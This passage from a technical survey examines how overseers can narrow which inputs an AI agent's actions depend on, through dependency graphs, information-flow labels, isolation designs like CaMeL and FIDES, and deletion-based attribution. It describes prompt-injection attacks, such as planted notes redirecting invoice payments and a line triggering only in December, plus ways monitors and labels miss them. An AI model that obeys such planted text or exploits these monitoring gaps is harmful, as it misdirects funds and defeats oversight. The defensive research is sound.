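A log avoids some of these problems because it can record which function ran, regardless of how the program chose it. But like a dynamic slice, it covers only one run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do. They distinguish several relations between the steps and data in a run, which differ in how anyone can establish them:

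| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | a model call received the notes file | the harness logs it |
| Generate | a search produced a list of results | the harness logs it |
| Update | a new note replaced an old one | logged if the memory keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Trigger | an incoming invoice started a run | logged if the harness starts the step in response to an event, otherwise inferred |
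| Depend on | without the note, the agent would have paid a different account | always inferred |

Only the last relation is the kind of dependency that matters for narrowing a check. To establish it, someone has to rerun the agent without the note or track the flow of information through the run. More detailed logs don't help, because even a record of every token can't show what the agent would have done without one of the documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable.

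The agent's own account of its reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for a dependency graph recovered from its code and logs, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

"Use" links are still valuable, because a step can't depend on a document that it never received, directly or through something else. If the harness logs everything that goes into each call, these links include every real dependency on documents and other recorded data, though they may also include false ones. Premise 2 then depends on the quality of the log and on nobody having changed it afterwards. The survey found that descriptions of existing systems report no protection that would reveal such a change. Without that protection, an intruder who can edit the log could remove the link to a planted note unnoticed.

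### Dependence explosion

Investigators of computer break-ins have long used links of this kind. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presents BackTracker, a program that starts from one sign of trouble, such as a suspicious file, and works backward to find the files and running programs that could have affected it. BackTracker displays the chains of events as a dependency graph. King and Chen used it to analyze several real attacks on computers they had set up as bait, and in each case it highlighted how the attacker had got in.

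This method works poorly for long-running programs. The computer's records show what a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between, so the safe assumption is that everything the program writes depends on everything it has read so far. The number of links then grows so quickly that the graph becomes hard to use, a problem known as dependence explosion.

Suppose an email program opens 100 messages one after another and saves an attachment from each. There are 100 real links, one from each message to its own attachment. But the graph links each attachment to every message opened up to that point, which makes 5,050 links. If the last attachment is malicious, the investigator has to consider 100 messages instead of one.

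One remedy is to divide the program's activity into units, such as the work on a single message, and assume dependencies only within each unit. This brings the total back down to 100. This assumption is safe only if the divisions are in the right places and nothing passes from one unit to the next.

The number of links grows the same way if version 2 of the invoice agent handles 100 invoices in one long conversation, because the context for the last payment contains all the earlier invoices. Most of the email program's 5,050 links are false, and better records of what happens inside the program would remove them. No improvement in logging would remove the agent's links, however, because its model reads the whole context on every call, for the reasons given in the previous section, so an earlier invoice could influence a later payment.

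The company can prevent dependencies that pass through a shared conversation by starting a new conversation for each invoice, but the notes file would still connect the runs. If the agent reads the file and adds to it in each run, the last payment can still depend on all 100 invoices, so the overseer has to inspect the notes or stop the agent from keeping them.

### A language model that proposes the edges

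If "use" links connect a payment to everything in the context, the overseer might ask a second language model which links mattered. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

AgentArmor builds a program dependence graph of the run in several steps:

1. It turns the log into a sequence of nodes for the prompts, tool calls and results.
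2. For each tool call, it gives a language model the earlier prompts and results, along with the agent's stated reasoning, and asks which of them led to the choice of tool. It adds an edge from each one the model names.
3. It asks the same question about each value that the agent passed to the tool.
4. It adds effects that the log doesn't show, using a registry of what each tool reads and changes. For example, a tool that copies a code repository also creates a folder.

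In an example from the AgentArmor paper, a user asks an agent to find emails from Alex. One of the emails contains an instruction to send Alex 10 dollars, and the agent tries to send the money. AgentArmor's language model traces the choice of payment tool, the recipient and the amount to that email. AgentArmor gives the email a low trust level, passes that level along the graph's edges to the payment, and blocks the payment.

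Wang, Liu and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email and online banking. AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73% to 72%. In a separate comparison of attack types with GPT-4o as the agent's model, it stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with false alarms in 2% of harmless cases. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped 85%, with 8% false alarms. Both models are now old, so the figures may differ for current ones.

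AgentArmor did much worse on the attacks the benchmark calls "direct". It stopped only 40% of these with GPT-4o, although few of them succeeded even without a defense. The user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, so AgentArmor treated the document's contents as trusted. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute most of its failures to situations like this. A perfect dependency graph would not have prevented them, because it would correctly show that the action came from the document. Preventing them would require checking whether the user would have approved of that particular instruction.

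### What a missed edge costs

The 93% therefore doesn't measure how many real edges the language model finds. The edges may have been right in some of the attacks that got through, and AgentArmor can stop an attack despite missing an edge. In the example with Alex, an edge from the email to either the recipient or the amount is enough to block the payment. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model misses an edge, though they acknowledge that its reasoning may be wrong and that attackers could exploit this.

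Missing edges are more dangerous than false ones. AgentArmor gives each value the lowest trust level among its sources, so a false edge can cause a false alarm but can't make a dangerous payment look safe. If the model had missed the edge from the email and traced everything about the payment to the user's request, the payment would have inherited the user's high trust level and gone through.

An overseer who uses the graph to decide what to read faces the same imbalance. With a false edge from the calendar, the overseer wastes a few minutes reading it. But suppose version 3 of the invoice agent pays Birch for Alder's invoice because of the planted note, and the language model traces the choice of vendor only to the invoice and the vendor table. The overseer reads both, finds nothing wrong with either, and concludes that the agent misread the invoice. The note stays in the file and can affect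 the next invoice from Alder. The missing edge also hides everything upstream of the note, including the earlier run in which the agent saved it.

Errors compound along a chain of events. If the model that proposes the edges finds each real edge 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will find every edge in a chain of five edges only 77% of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because this model reads the same emails and documents as the agent. A fraudster could add a sentence to the planted note to mislead the model, such as a claim that the note is an old record with no bearing on payments.

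This approach doesn't reduce the total amount of reading either, since the second model has to read the whole log. Building the graph took about 13,600 tokens and 70% of AgentArmor's 21-second running time. That is little compared with an hour of a person's time, but the overseer then has to trust the second model's judgment about what to leave out. It is safer to use the proposed edges to decide what to read first, or to add items to a scope the overseer has justified in some other way.

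## Information-flow labels and isolation: making the cone smaller by design

When one model reads everything, nearly everything is in the cone of influence. Some developers avoid this by building the agent so that certain text never reaches the part that makes a decision. Their methods come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data comes from and where it may go. Most of these developers want to stop prompt injection, but an overseer can use the same guarantees to decide what not to inspect.

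### Noninterference

Security researchers call the strongest of these guarantees noninterference, an idea that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let x stand for the inputs the overseer wants to leave out, y for all the other inputs, and out(x, y) for the output. The inputs in x do not interfere with the output if

out(x, y) = out(x′, y) for all x, x′ and y.

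In words, changing x never changes the output. For the invoice agent, x might be the notes file and the output might be which account gets paid. This means that the output does not depend on x, but over a whole run instead of a single step.

A sound slice gives this guarantee for every run that halts. Suppose a slice for the account paid omits the notes file. The slice produces the same account whatever the notes contain, because none of its statements reads them. By Weiser's definition, the original program must produce the same account as the slice whenever the original halts. So if two runs of the original differ only in the notes file, and both halt, they pay the same account. A slicer may also keep an input that has no effect, such as x in y = x − x, so an input's presence in the slice does not prove that it affects the result.

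The argument covers only runs that halt, so it gives only *termination-insensitive* noninterference, which allows the notes to affect whether the program finishes. It also ignores how long the program takes, which can reveal information to an observer who times it. Slicing and noninterference also differ when a system releases information on purpose, for example when a clerk approves a payment because of an email. A slicer keeps the email in the slice, but noninterference fails, so researchers need a weaker definition that permits only the approved release.

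### Labels that travel with data

The harness can enforce such a guarantee while an agent runs by attaching a label to every value. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme. The simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the agent computes a value from several others, the new value gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that covers them all. The join is U if any of the labels is U, and T otherwise. Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read a value. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

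A label can also list everyone who may have written to a value, and the join then combines the lists. If labels list documents instead of people, the label on a payment shows which documents could have influenced the payment. The overseer can then read part of the cone of influence from this label, without searching a graph.

Labels spread quickly when an agent has only one conversation. The harness cannot tell which parts of the context the model used, so it gives the model's output the join of all their labels. The output then becomes part of the context. Nothing in this process turns U back into T, so after the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes in that conversation is untrusted. (Some systems drop labels whose measured influence is small, which is only as safe as the measurement.)

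If a policy requires trusted input for payments or messages, the agent can no longer make payments or send messages. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Without policy checks or attacks, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. With policy checks, its completion rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%.

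### CaMeL: planning before reading

The alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes its three main parts:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see untrusted data.
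- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores the quarantined model's answers in labelled variables, and checks a policy before each tool call.

An instruction planted in an email can change the value of a variable but cannot add a step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an attacker can still manipulate what the quarantined model returns, so CaMeL also needs the policies.

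Nobody has proved that CaMeL tracks labels correctly, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a case in which it does not. An agent has access to a secret bank balance, and its program has two variables, tmp and rich, which both start as true:

1. If the balance is above a threshold, set tmp to false.
2. If tmp is true, set rich to false.
3. If rich is true, send an email.

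If the balance is high, tmp becomes false, the program skips the assignment in step 2, and rich stays true. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so rich still counts as public. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Dynamic slices miss this kind of leak too, because they also leave out checks that changed nothing in that run.

The standard fix is to stop the run if the program tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Whether the run stops still reveals one bit, which termination-insensitive guarantees allow. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a retry loop that does not track labels, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

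Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With policies, CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 attacked runs that completed, but it finished only 18 of 48 ordinary tasks with each model. Without policies, it finished 32 and 34 of the 48, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separation of its two internal models therefore stopped most of these attacks by itself. Adding the policies doubled the number of unfinished tasks, from 30 of 96 to 60.

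### FIDES: hiding data until the planner needs it

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed a system called FIDES. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the rest of the conversation carries the variable's label.

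Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It covers secret data that moves into a public place along the path the agent took, but not what an observer could infer from the choice of path. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic.

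Explicit secrecy alone would not be enough for an overseer of payments, because it doesn't cover the choice of path, which includes whether the agent pays at all. FIDES adds a policy that allows a consequential action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.

In the GPT-4o tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with policies. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. That is more than the ordinary agent completed under policy checks, but much less than it completed without them.

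### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would cover any agent a developer could write, including agents that write and run their own code. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value and the conversation with the model carry labels. A program can clear the conversation or work in a temporary copy of it, so developers can build a quarantined model from ordinary commands instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

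Since a language model's output is partly random, their theorem is about probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in inputs that should not matter. For each possible result, note the larger of its two probabilities. The theorem says that these larger values add up to at most 1. Three hypothetical agents show what this permits:

| With one notes file | With another notes file | Sum of the larger values | Permitted? |
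|---|---|---|---|
| pays Alder 90%, never finishes 10% | pays Alder 70%, never finishes 30% | 0.9 | yes |
| pays Alder 100% | pays Alder 90%, pays Birch 10% | 1.1 | no |
| pays Alder 50%, never finishes 50% | pays Birch 50%, never finishes 50% | 1.0 | yes |

The third agent shows that the theorem's guarantee is weaker when runs may not finish. Every payment goes to Alder with one notes file and to Birch with the other, yet this is consistent with the theorem. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two sets of results (half the sum of the differences in probability) cannot exceed the average probability of not finishing, which is 50% here. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical. An overseer who relies on the theorem therefore needs to know how often runs stall or the harness blocks them.

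The proof is closely related to slicing. For a simpler language, Smith and Alpízar cut every computation that involved secrets out of the program and used the remaining slice to bound the original program's probabilities. This does not work for an agent that writes code as it goes, because there is no complete program to cut. Garby and colleagues instead define a second way to run the program, which skips a computation once its label shows that the observer should not see it. This shortened run treats the two inputs identically. Because the skipped computations can no longer get stuck, it also reaches each visible result with at least as high a probability as the original program does on either input. These probabilities add up to at most 1.

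The proof is computer-checked and covers the program that actually calls the model. It holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker controls the output, but it assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. The theorem protects a real agent only if the developer also labels the data sources correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive tool.

Their agent, Randori, first practises its plan on simulated tools, so that untrusted data in real error messages cannot influence the code. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs on banking tasks (75%), twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. But the 48 runs cover just 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Many of the attacks were also easy to block, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the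 attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels, and 2 of the 423 attacks in that group succeeded.

### Checking an agent's program before it runs

Labels catch forbidden flows during a run. A static taint check looks for them in the program's text by following data forward through the dependency graph, from untrusted sources to sensitive operations. A slicer would search the same graph backward.

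DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* describes a checker of about 200 lines for agents written in a logic-based language. The checker marks user input, outside parameters and all language-model outputs as tainted, then marks everything the program computes from them, repeating until nothing new becomes tainted. It gives a warning if tainted data reaches the model's system instructions or a tool that runs code, and a milder one if a model call inherits a conversation containing untrusted text. It analyzes each clause of the program separately and can miss a flow from one clause to another, so the absence of a warning does not prove that an input is irrelevant.

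According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's plans are hard to check this way because they inherit Python features such as reflection and errors that change the order of execution. Other researchers have moved to languages whose compilers can enforce the rules.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, and a program runs only if Haskell's type checker accepts it. In one example, the function that adds entries to a bibliography accepts only "trusted" entries, and only the function that fetches entries from a certain database can create them. The model can sort and filter the entries but cannot add an invented one. A developer could protect the invoice agent similarly by defining a type for listed accounts. If only the table lookup can create values of that type and the payment function accepts nothing else, the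 weak property holds whatever code the model writes in between.

Their system, ELBA, can also use labels at run time. To simulate the worst case, Zhou and colleagues made the parts of the agent that had read a planted instruction obey it. With policies, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models, but completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks. Without policies, it completed 67% to 76%, but up to 42% of the attacks succeeded.

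*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the types of the programming language Scala to protect secrets. The agent's code can process a classified file only with functions that the compiler has shown to have no side effects, such as printing or sending data. No secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. The guarantee doesn't cover timing, termination or what outside programs do after the agent starts them.

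### One invoice with labels at every step

In version 3 of the invoice agent, a single model reads the invoice text, vendor table, calendar, notes file and chat message, and chooses the vendor id. The labels of the id and the account paid therefore list all five items.

Suppose the developers rebuild version 3 with isolation. A planner receives only the instruction "pay the vendor named in this invoice", and a quarantined model receives only the invoice text, the vendor table and the planner's query.

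| Step | Result | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner writes the plan | plan | instruction |
| 2. The harness loads the invoice | invoice text | invoice |
| 3. The harness loads the vendor table | vendor table | table |
| 4. The quarantined model chooses a vendor | vendor id | instruction, invoice, table |
| 5. Code looks up the id in the table | account to pay | instruction, invoice, table |
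| 6. The harness finds no other sources in the label and allows the payment | payment | instruction, invoice, table |
| 7. The agent records the payment in its notes | new notes file | instruction, invoice, table, notes |

No label before the payment includes the calendar, the old notes file or the chat message. If the harness enforces noninterference, their contents cannot affect which account the agent pays, so the overseer does not need to inspect any of the three for either the strong or the weak property. Tests with an empty notes file also become more informative, because their results still apply when the file is not empty.

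The overseer still has to inspect the plan, the invoice text, the vendor table, the lookup code and the harness. The strong property can still fail, because a sentence in the invoice saying that Birch now handles Alder's billing might lead the quarantined model to choose Birch. The same sentence in a planted note no longer has any effect. The weak property does not need isolation, because the lookup already guarantees it for any vendor id.

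For this to work, the labels have to name the data's sources. If the only labels were T and U, the vendor id would be untrusted because the invoice comes from outside, and the overseer could not tell whether the notes had influenced it too. Labels also have to stay with stored data. If the agent saved the new notes file without its label and treated it as trusted the next day, today's invoice could influence tomorrow's payments unnoticed.

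### When the next step depends on untrusted text

A fixed plan works for invoices because the steps are always the same. But a user might ask the agent to do whatever a landlord's letter requests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that the dual-LLM pattern has no solution for such tasks, since the planner can't know the steps without reading the letter. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as requiring the planner to see some of the data, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

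FIDES has a partial solution for simple decisions. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and see only the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. With n possible answers, an attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. But if the vendor table contains only Alder and Birch, the vendor id is a single bit that still determines who gets paid, so the overseer also has to consider what an attacker would gain by changing the answer.

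*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read untrusted text in a temporary branch of its conversation that can return only a value from a fixed set. The authors acknowledge that an attacker could still make the branch return the wrong value. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test episodes with the defenses on, and the agent completed 64.2% to 91% of its tasks.

When the task is to follow a document's instructions, labels cannot separate an honest document from a fraudulent one. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent followed the user's request and paid the attacker. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and treats it as outside what its system defends against. In such a task the file belongs in the cone, and the overseer has to read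 it.

### When a person approves a release

Suppose the notes file says that Alder has a new bank account, and the agent asks a clerk whether it may use the number. The clerk could *endorse* the notes, which changes their label to trusted, or approve only this payment.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email that lists ten tasks. A person can endorse the email once instead of approving each of the ten resulting actions, but the endorsement also covers any planted line they overlooked. APPA ties each approval to one exact tool call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the agent has to ask again next time. If the clerk wrongly approves one payment to Alder's supposed new account, the company loses that payment, but if the clerk wrongly endorses the notes, the agent may use that account for every later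 Alder invoice it handles with those notes.

Noninterference fails either way, because without the note the clerk would not have received the request. So Kravchenko and colleagues claim only that every exception is authorized and recorded. But Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement, which changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted, cannot make a secret public, because their system keeps trust labels separate from secrecy labels.

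An approval therefore brings the note back into the overseer's scope, along with whatever the clerk saw when deciding. The overseer can use a log of approvals to find where to look, but not to determine whether the clerk read the request carefully. An attacker may also try to control what the request displays, a problem that Kolluri and colleagues leave for future work.

### Whether isolation costs too much

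These systems stop attacks partly by blocking useful work. CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed, and ELBA's reduced completed tasks by 33% to 44%, depending on the model. Newer models resist many attacks unaided, so a company might reasonably ask whether it needs these systems. In ordinary tests, before Zhou and colleagues forced the agents to obey planted instructions, every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policies.

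Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons leave out the work of human approval. They argue that, in practice, an agent without these defenses has to ask a person before each consequential action, so a fair test should count the tasks each agent completes without asking. They built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and told its planner about the labels and policies so that it could avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

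This is a good reply for companies that require approval of every such action. It is weaker for the many users who let agents run with little supervision, because they would notice the refusals but be spared few approval requests.

The loss in performance may also shrink as models improve. With policy checks off, FIDES completed 23.7% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3% fewer with the stronger o1. Odersky and colleagues found that agents writing typed programs did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on customer-service tasks than agents making ordinary tool calls, and about 1.7 points worse on coding tasks. Those tests measured the effect of using a stricter language, not the effect of enforcing strict policies.

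An overseer who wants to leave a document unread cannot rely on the model's resistance to attacks. A model may ignore every planted instruction in a test and still answer differently because of unrelated text, as the experiments with meaningless words showed. Isolation removes that influence for any text it keeps away from the decision. The invoice agent loses little from isolation, though if Alder does change banks, a note saying so will have no effect and someone will have to update the vendor table.

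## Estimating influence by deleting and rerunning

Isolation requires rebuilding the agent, but an overseer often has to judge an agent that somebody else built. The overseer can instead experiment on the finished agent by deleting one piece of the context, rerunning the agent and comparing the two actions. The overseer keeps the piece in the scope if the action changes and skips it otherwise. This method needs no list of update rules and often no access to the model's internals, but it can miss real dependencies, so the resulting scope isn't sound.

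### Slicing a program by trial and error

Software engineers use this approach on programs that they can't fully analyze. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, introduced observation-based slicing for systems that mix several programming languages or contain components without source code. Their tool only needs to be able to build the program and run it:

1. Run the program on a set of test inputs and record the value of the chosen variable each time the program reaches the chosen statement.
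2. Delete a line. If the rest no longer builds, delete the next line or two as well.
3. Run the shortened program on the same inputs. If it gives the same recorded values, keep the deletion. Otherwise, put the lines back.
4. Work through the program from the last line to the first, and repeat until a full pass deletes nothing.

The result resembles a dynamic slice, but it reproduces the values for every input in the test set. The tool has confirmed this by running the result on each input.

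The method is slow. Binkley and colleagues applied ORBS to two source files of the bash shell, with bash's own arithmetic tests as inputs. ORBS deleted 9,417 of the 10,804 lines, but this took 42,793 compilations and almost six hours. *The Impact of Program Reduction on Automated Program Repair* (2024) reports median times of about 7 and 34 hours for two collections of Java code.

That paper also describes a deletion that ORBS wrongly accepted. The deletion changed a value inside the program, but the old and new values looked the same when printed, so ORBS found no difference. An overseer who compares only which account was paid could similarly miss a deletion that changes the amount.

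### Deleting parts of a context

The simplest version for language models is leave-one-out. It removes each source, such as a document or a sentence, from the context in turn and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original response. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation required, such as testing large blocks of text before their parts or using a smaller model as a stand-in. Smaller stand-ins match the real model's results less closely.

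*ContextCite* (2024) instead removes many sources at once, at random. Let vᵢ be 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response with the remaining sources. After a number of random deletions, the method fits a simple formula to the results:

log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of source i. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, keeping only those the data clearly support, so the method can work with fewer tests than sources. One example in the paper uses 32 random deletions for a context of 98 sentences.

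This saving relies on two assumptions, that only a few sources matter and that their effects roughly add up. Both are reasonable when one or two sentences of a document answer the question, but an agent's context may violate them both.

### Testing why an agent called a tool

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) uses reruns to stop prompt injection. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the system reruns the model with the same instructions and earlier actions, but with a rewritten version of everything the tools have returned. A second language model does this rewriting by turning structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. For example, an instruction to email a file becomes a statement that the text contains a request to email it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.

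If the model proposes the same call again, the agent makes the call. If it proposes a call to the same tool with different values, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't propose using that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, average of four types | Time per task during one type of attack |
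|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 s |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 s |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 s |

AttriGuard's lead over the undefended agent may be due to chance, since there were only 92 ordinary tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Both models are now old.

He and colleagues then let an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defense try each of 61 attack tasks up to 200 times. The attacker succeeded on 4 of the tasks with Gemini and 6 with Llama, even though AttriGuard used its stricter setting. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent open a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, which made opening the site look like a sensible part of the user's task.

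The main limitation for an overseer is that AttriGuard removes commands but tries to keep facts. Suppose the notes file in version 2 of the invoice agent says that Alder's account is now 9999. The rewritten note contains the same number, so the model may well propose the same payment, and AttriGuard would let it through even though it depends on the note. A call that passes this test can therefore still depend on text the overseer has not read.

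### Dropping labels from inputs with little influence

Information-flow systems normally give a model's output the labels of everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this the only assumption anyone can currently make, and suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information the output carries about each input. If those estimates were reliable, the system could drop the labels of inputs that made no difference to the output.

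Costa and colleagues describe one such proposal, by Siddiqui and others. Siddiqui's method identifies the messages that influenced a response, regenerates the response from those messages alone, and gives the new response only their labels. Regenerating the response is safer than just deleting the excluded messages' labels, because the model no longer sees those messages. But the excluded messages may have affected which messages the method kept, so a little influence can remain.

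*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures a passage's influence without deleting it. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates, in bits, how much one could learn from the output about a small random change to the passage's embeddings. In the paper's example, a hiring agent recommends an unqualified candidate whose CV contains a planted instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

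A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the estimate doesn't understate this flow, but the proof covers only very small changes around one fixed prompt. Replacing one notes file with another is a large change, so a low score doesn't show that the replacement would leave the payment unchanged.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, point out another problem with measures of this kind. Their signal contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it produced. If an invoice makes the model 99.9% sure of a vendor id, the factor is 0.001, and the invoice can appear to have almost no influence because it determined the answer. Such confidence is common in their data, where Qwen3-8B gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability for one in five outputs.

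Sightline instead records how much the model attends to each input when producing the output, and learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. Xu and colleagues prove that these patterns can't establish that an input is irrelevant, since a model may barely attend to an input that decides its output. They therefore use labeled calls to set the threshold for dropping inputs, so that the average share of missed influences stays below a chosen level.

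At a level of 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and dropped 43.9% to 65.6% of the irrelevant inputs, depending on the model. But only 12% to 14% of the inputs were irrelevant, because programmers rarely put text in a prompt for no reason. An overseer using Sightline could therefore skip only about 5% to 9% of the inputs. An agent's long context may contain more irrelevant inputs, and in one test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

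The 1% figure is an average, and it applies to new calls only if they resemble the labeled ones. A fraudster who writes a note for the invoice agent has no reason to imitate the labeled calls. The figure also measures only influence within a recorded call, not what a different notes file would do.

### Two causes that hide each other

Two examples show how a deletion test can miss a dependency. In both, inputs a and b can be 0 or 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0.

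| a | b | a or b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the output is "a or b" and both inputs are 1. Deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1. An overseer who tests them one at a time concludes that neither matters and skips both, although deleting both would change the output to 0.

Binkley and colleagues give the example of a short program that sets a and b to 1 and then divides 5 by a + b. Deleting either assignment leaves the program's final output unchanged, because that output depends only on whether the result is positive. Deleting both makes the program divide by zero and crash. An older method called critical slicing tests each line separately, then removes every line whose deletion alone left the output unchanged. In their comparison, 26 of its 37 slices were invalid, because 21 didn't compile and 5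 produced wrong values.

The same thing can happen in version 3 of the invoice agent. Suppose the notes file and the chat message both say that Birch now handles Alder's billing, and the model chooses Birch for Alder's invoice. If the overseer deletes only one of them and reruns the model, it still has the other and chooses Birch again. Each test therefore suggests that the deleted item is irrelevant.

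ORBS avoids this mistake by making each successful deletion permanent before trying the next. If the overseer deletes the chat message and leaves it out, deleting the notes changes the vendor, so the notes stay in scope. The overseer then reads the notes and finds the false line, but correcting the notes isn't enough. The real agent still receives the chat message, so the overseer has to repeat the test after every correction.

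Random deletions can also reveal a pair of copies. If each input has a 50% chance of staying, the output of "a or b" is always 1 when a stays and is 1 half the time when a is deleted. A linear fit therefore gives each input a weight of 0.5. However, the weights shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the same statement, removing one changes the output only if the other nine are also gone, so its weight is 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. There is only a 3% chance that at least one of 32 random deletions removes all ten.

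Xu and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They scored each method by how well it separated inputs the model used from those it didn't, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the content appeared twice, leave-one-out scored between 54.0 and 68.8, while Sightline's attention measure scored at least 99.0. Repetition is probably common in an agent's context, since emails quote earlier emails and the agent's notes often repeat documents that are still there.

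### A cause that stays inactive during the test

Suppose the output is `a and b`, and `b` is 0 in every test. The output is then 0 with or without `a`, so deleting `a` changes nothing. When `b` is 1, the output equals `a`, but running more tests with `b` at 0 will never reveal this.

For example, the planted line in the notes file of version 3 might be "Birch handles Alder's billing *in December*." An overseer who tests the agent on 500 invoices in November, with and without the notes, may find no difference. The agent then starts paying Birch on December 1. Here a is the planted line and b is the month shown in the calendar. Deleting the calendar in November would not have revealed the problem either.

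Binkley and colleagues got a larger example when they added a third bash file, which matches file-name patterns, to their ORBS test. The inputs were still arithmetic, so bash never used this file, and ORBS deleted all but six of its 1,100 lines. That result is correct for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the file has no effect on what bash does in general, because people often use file-name patterns.

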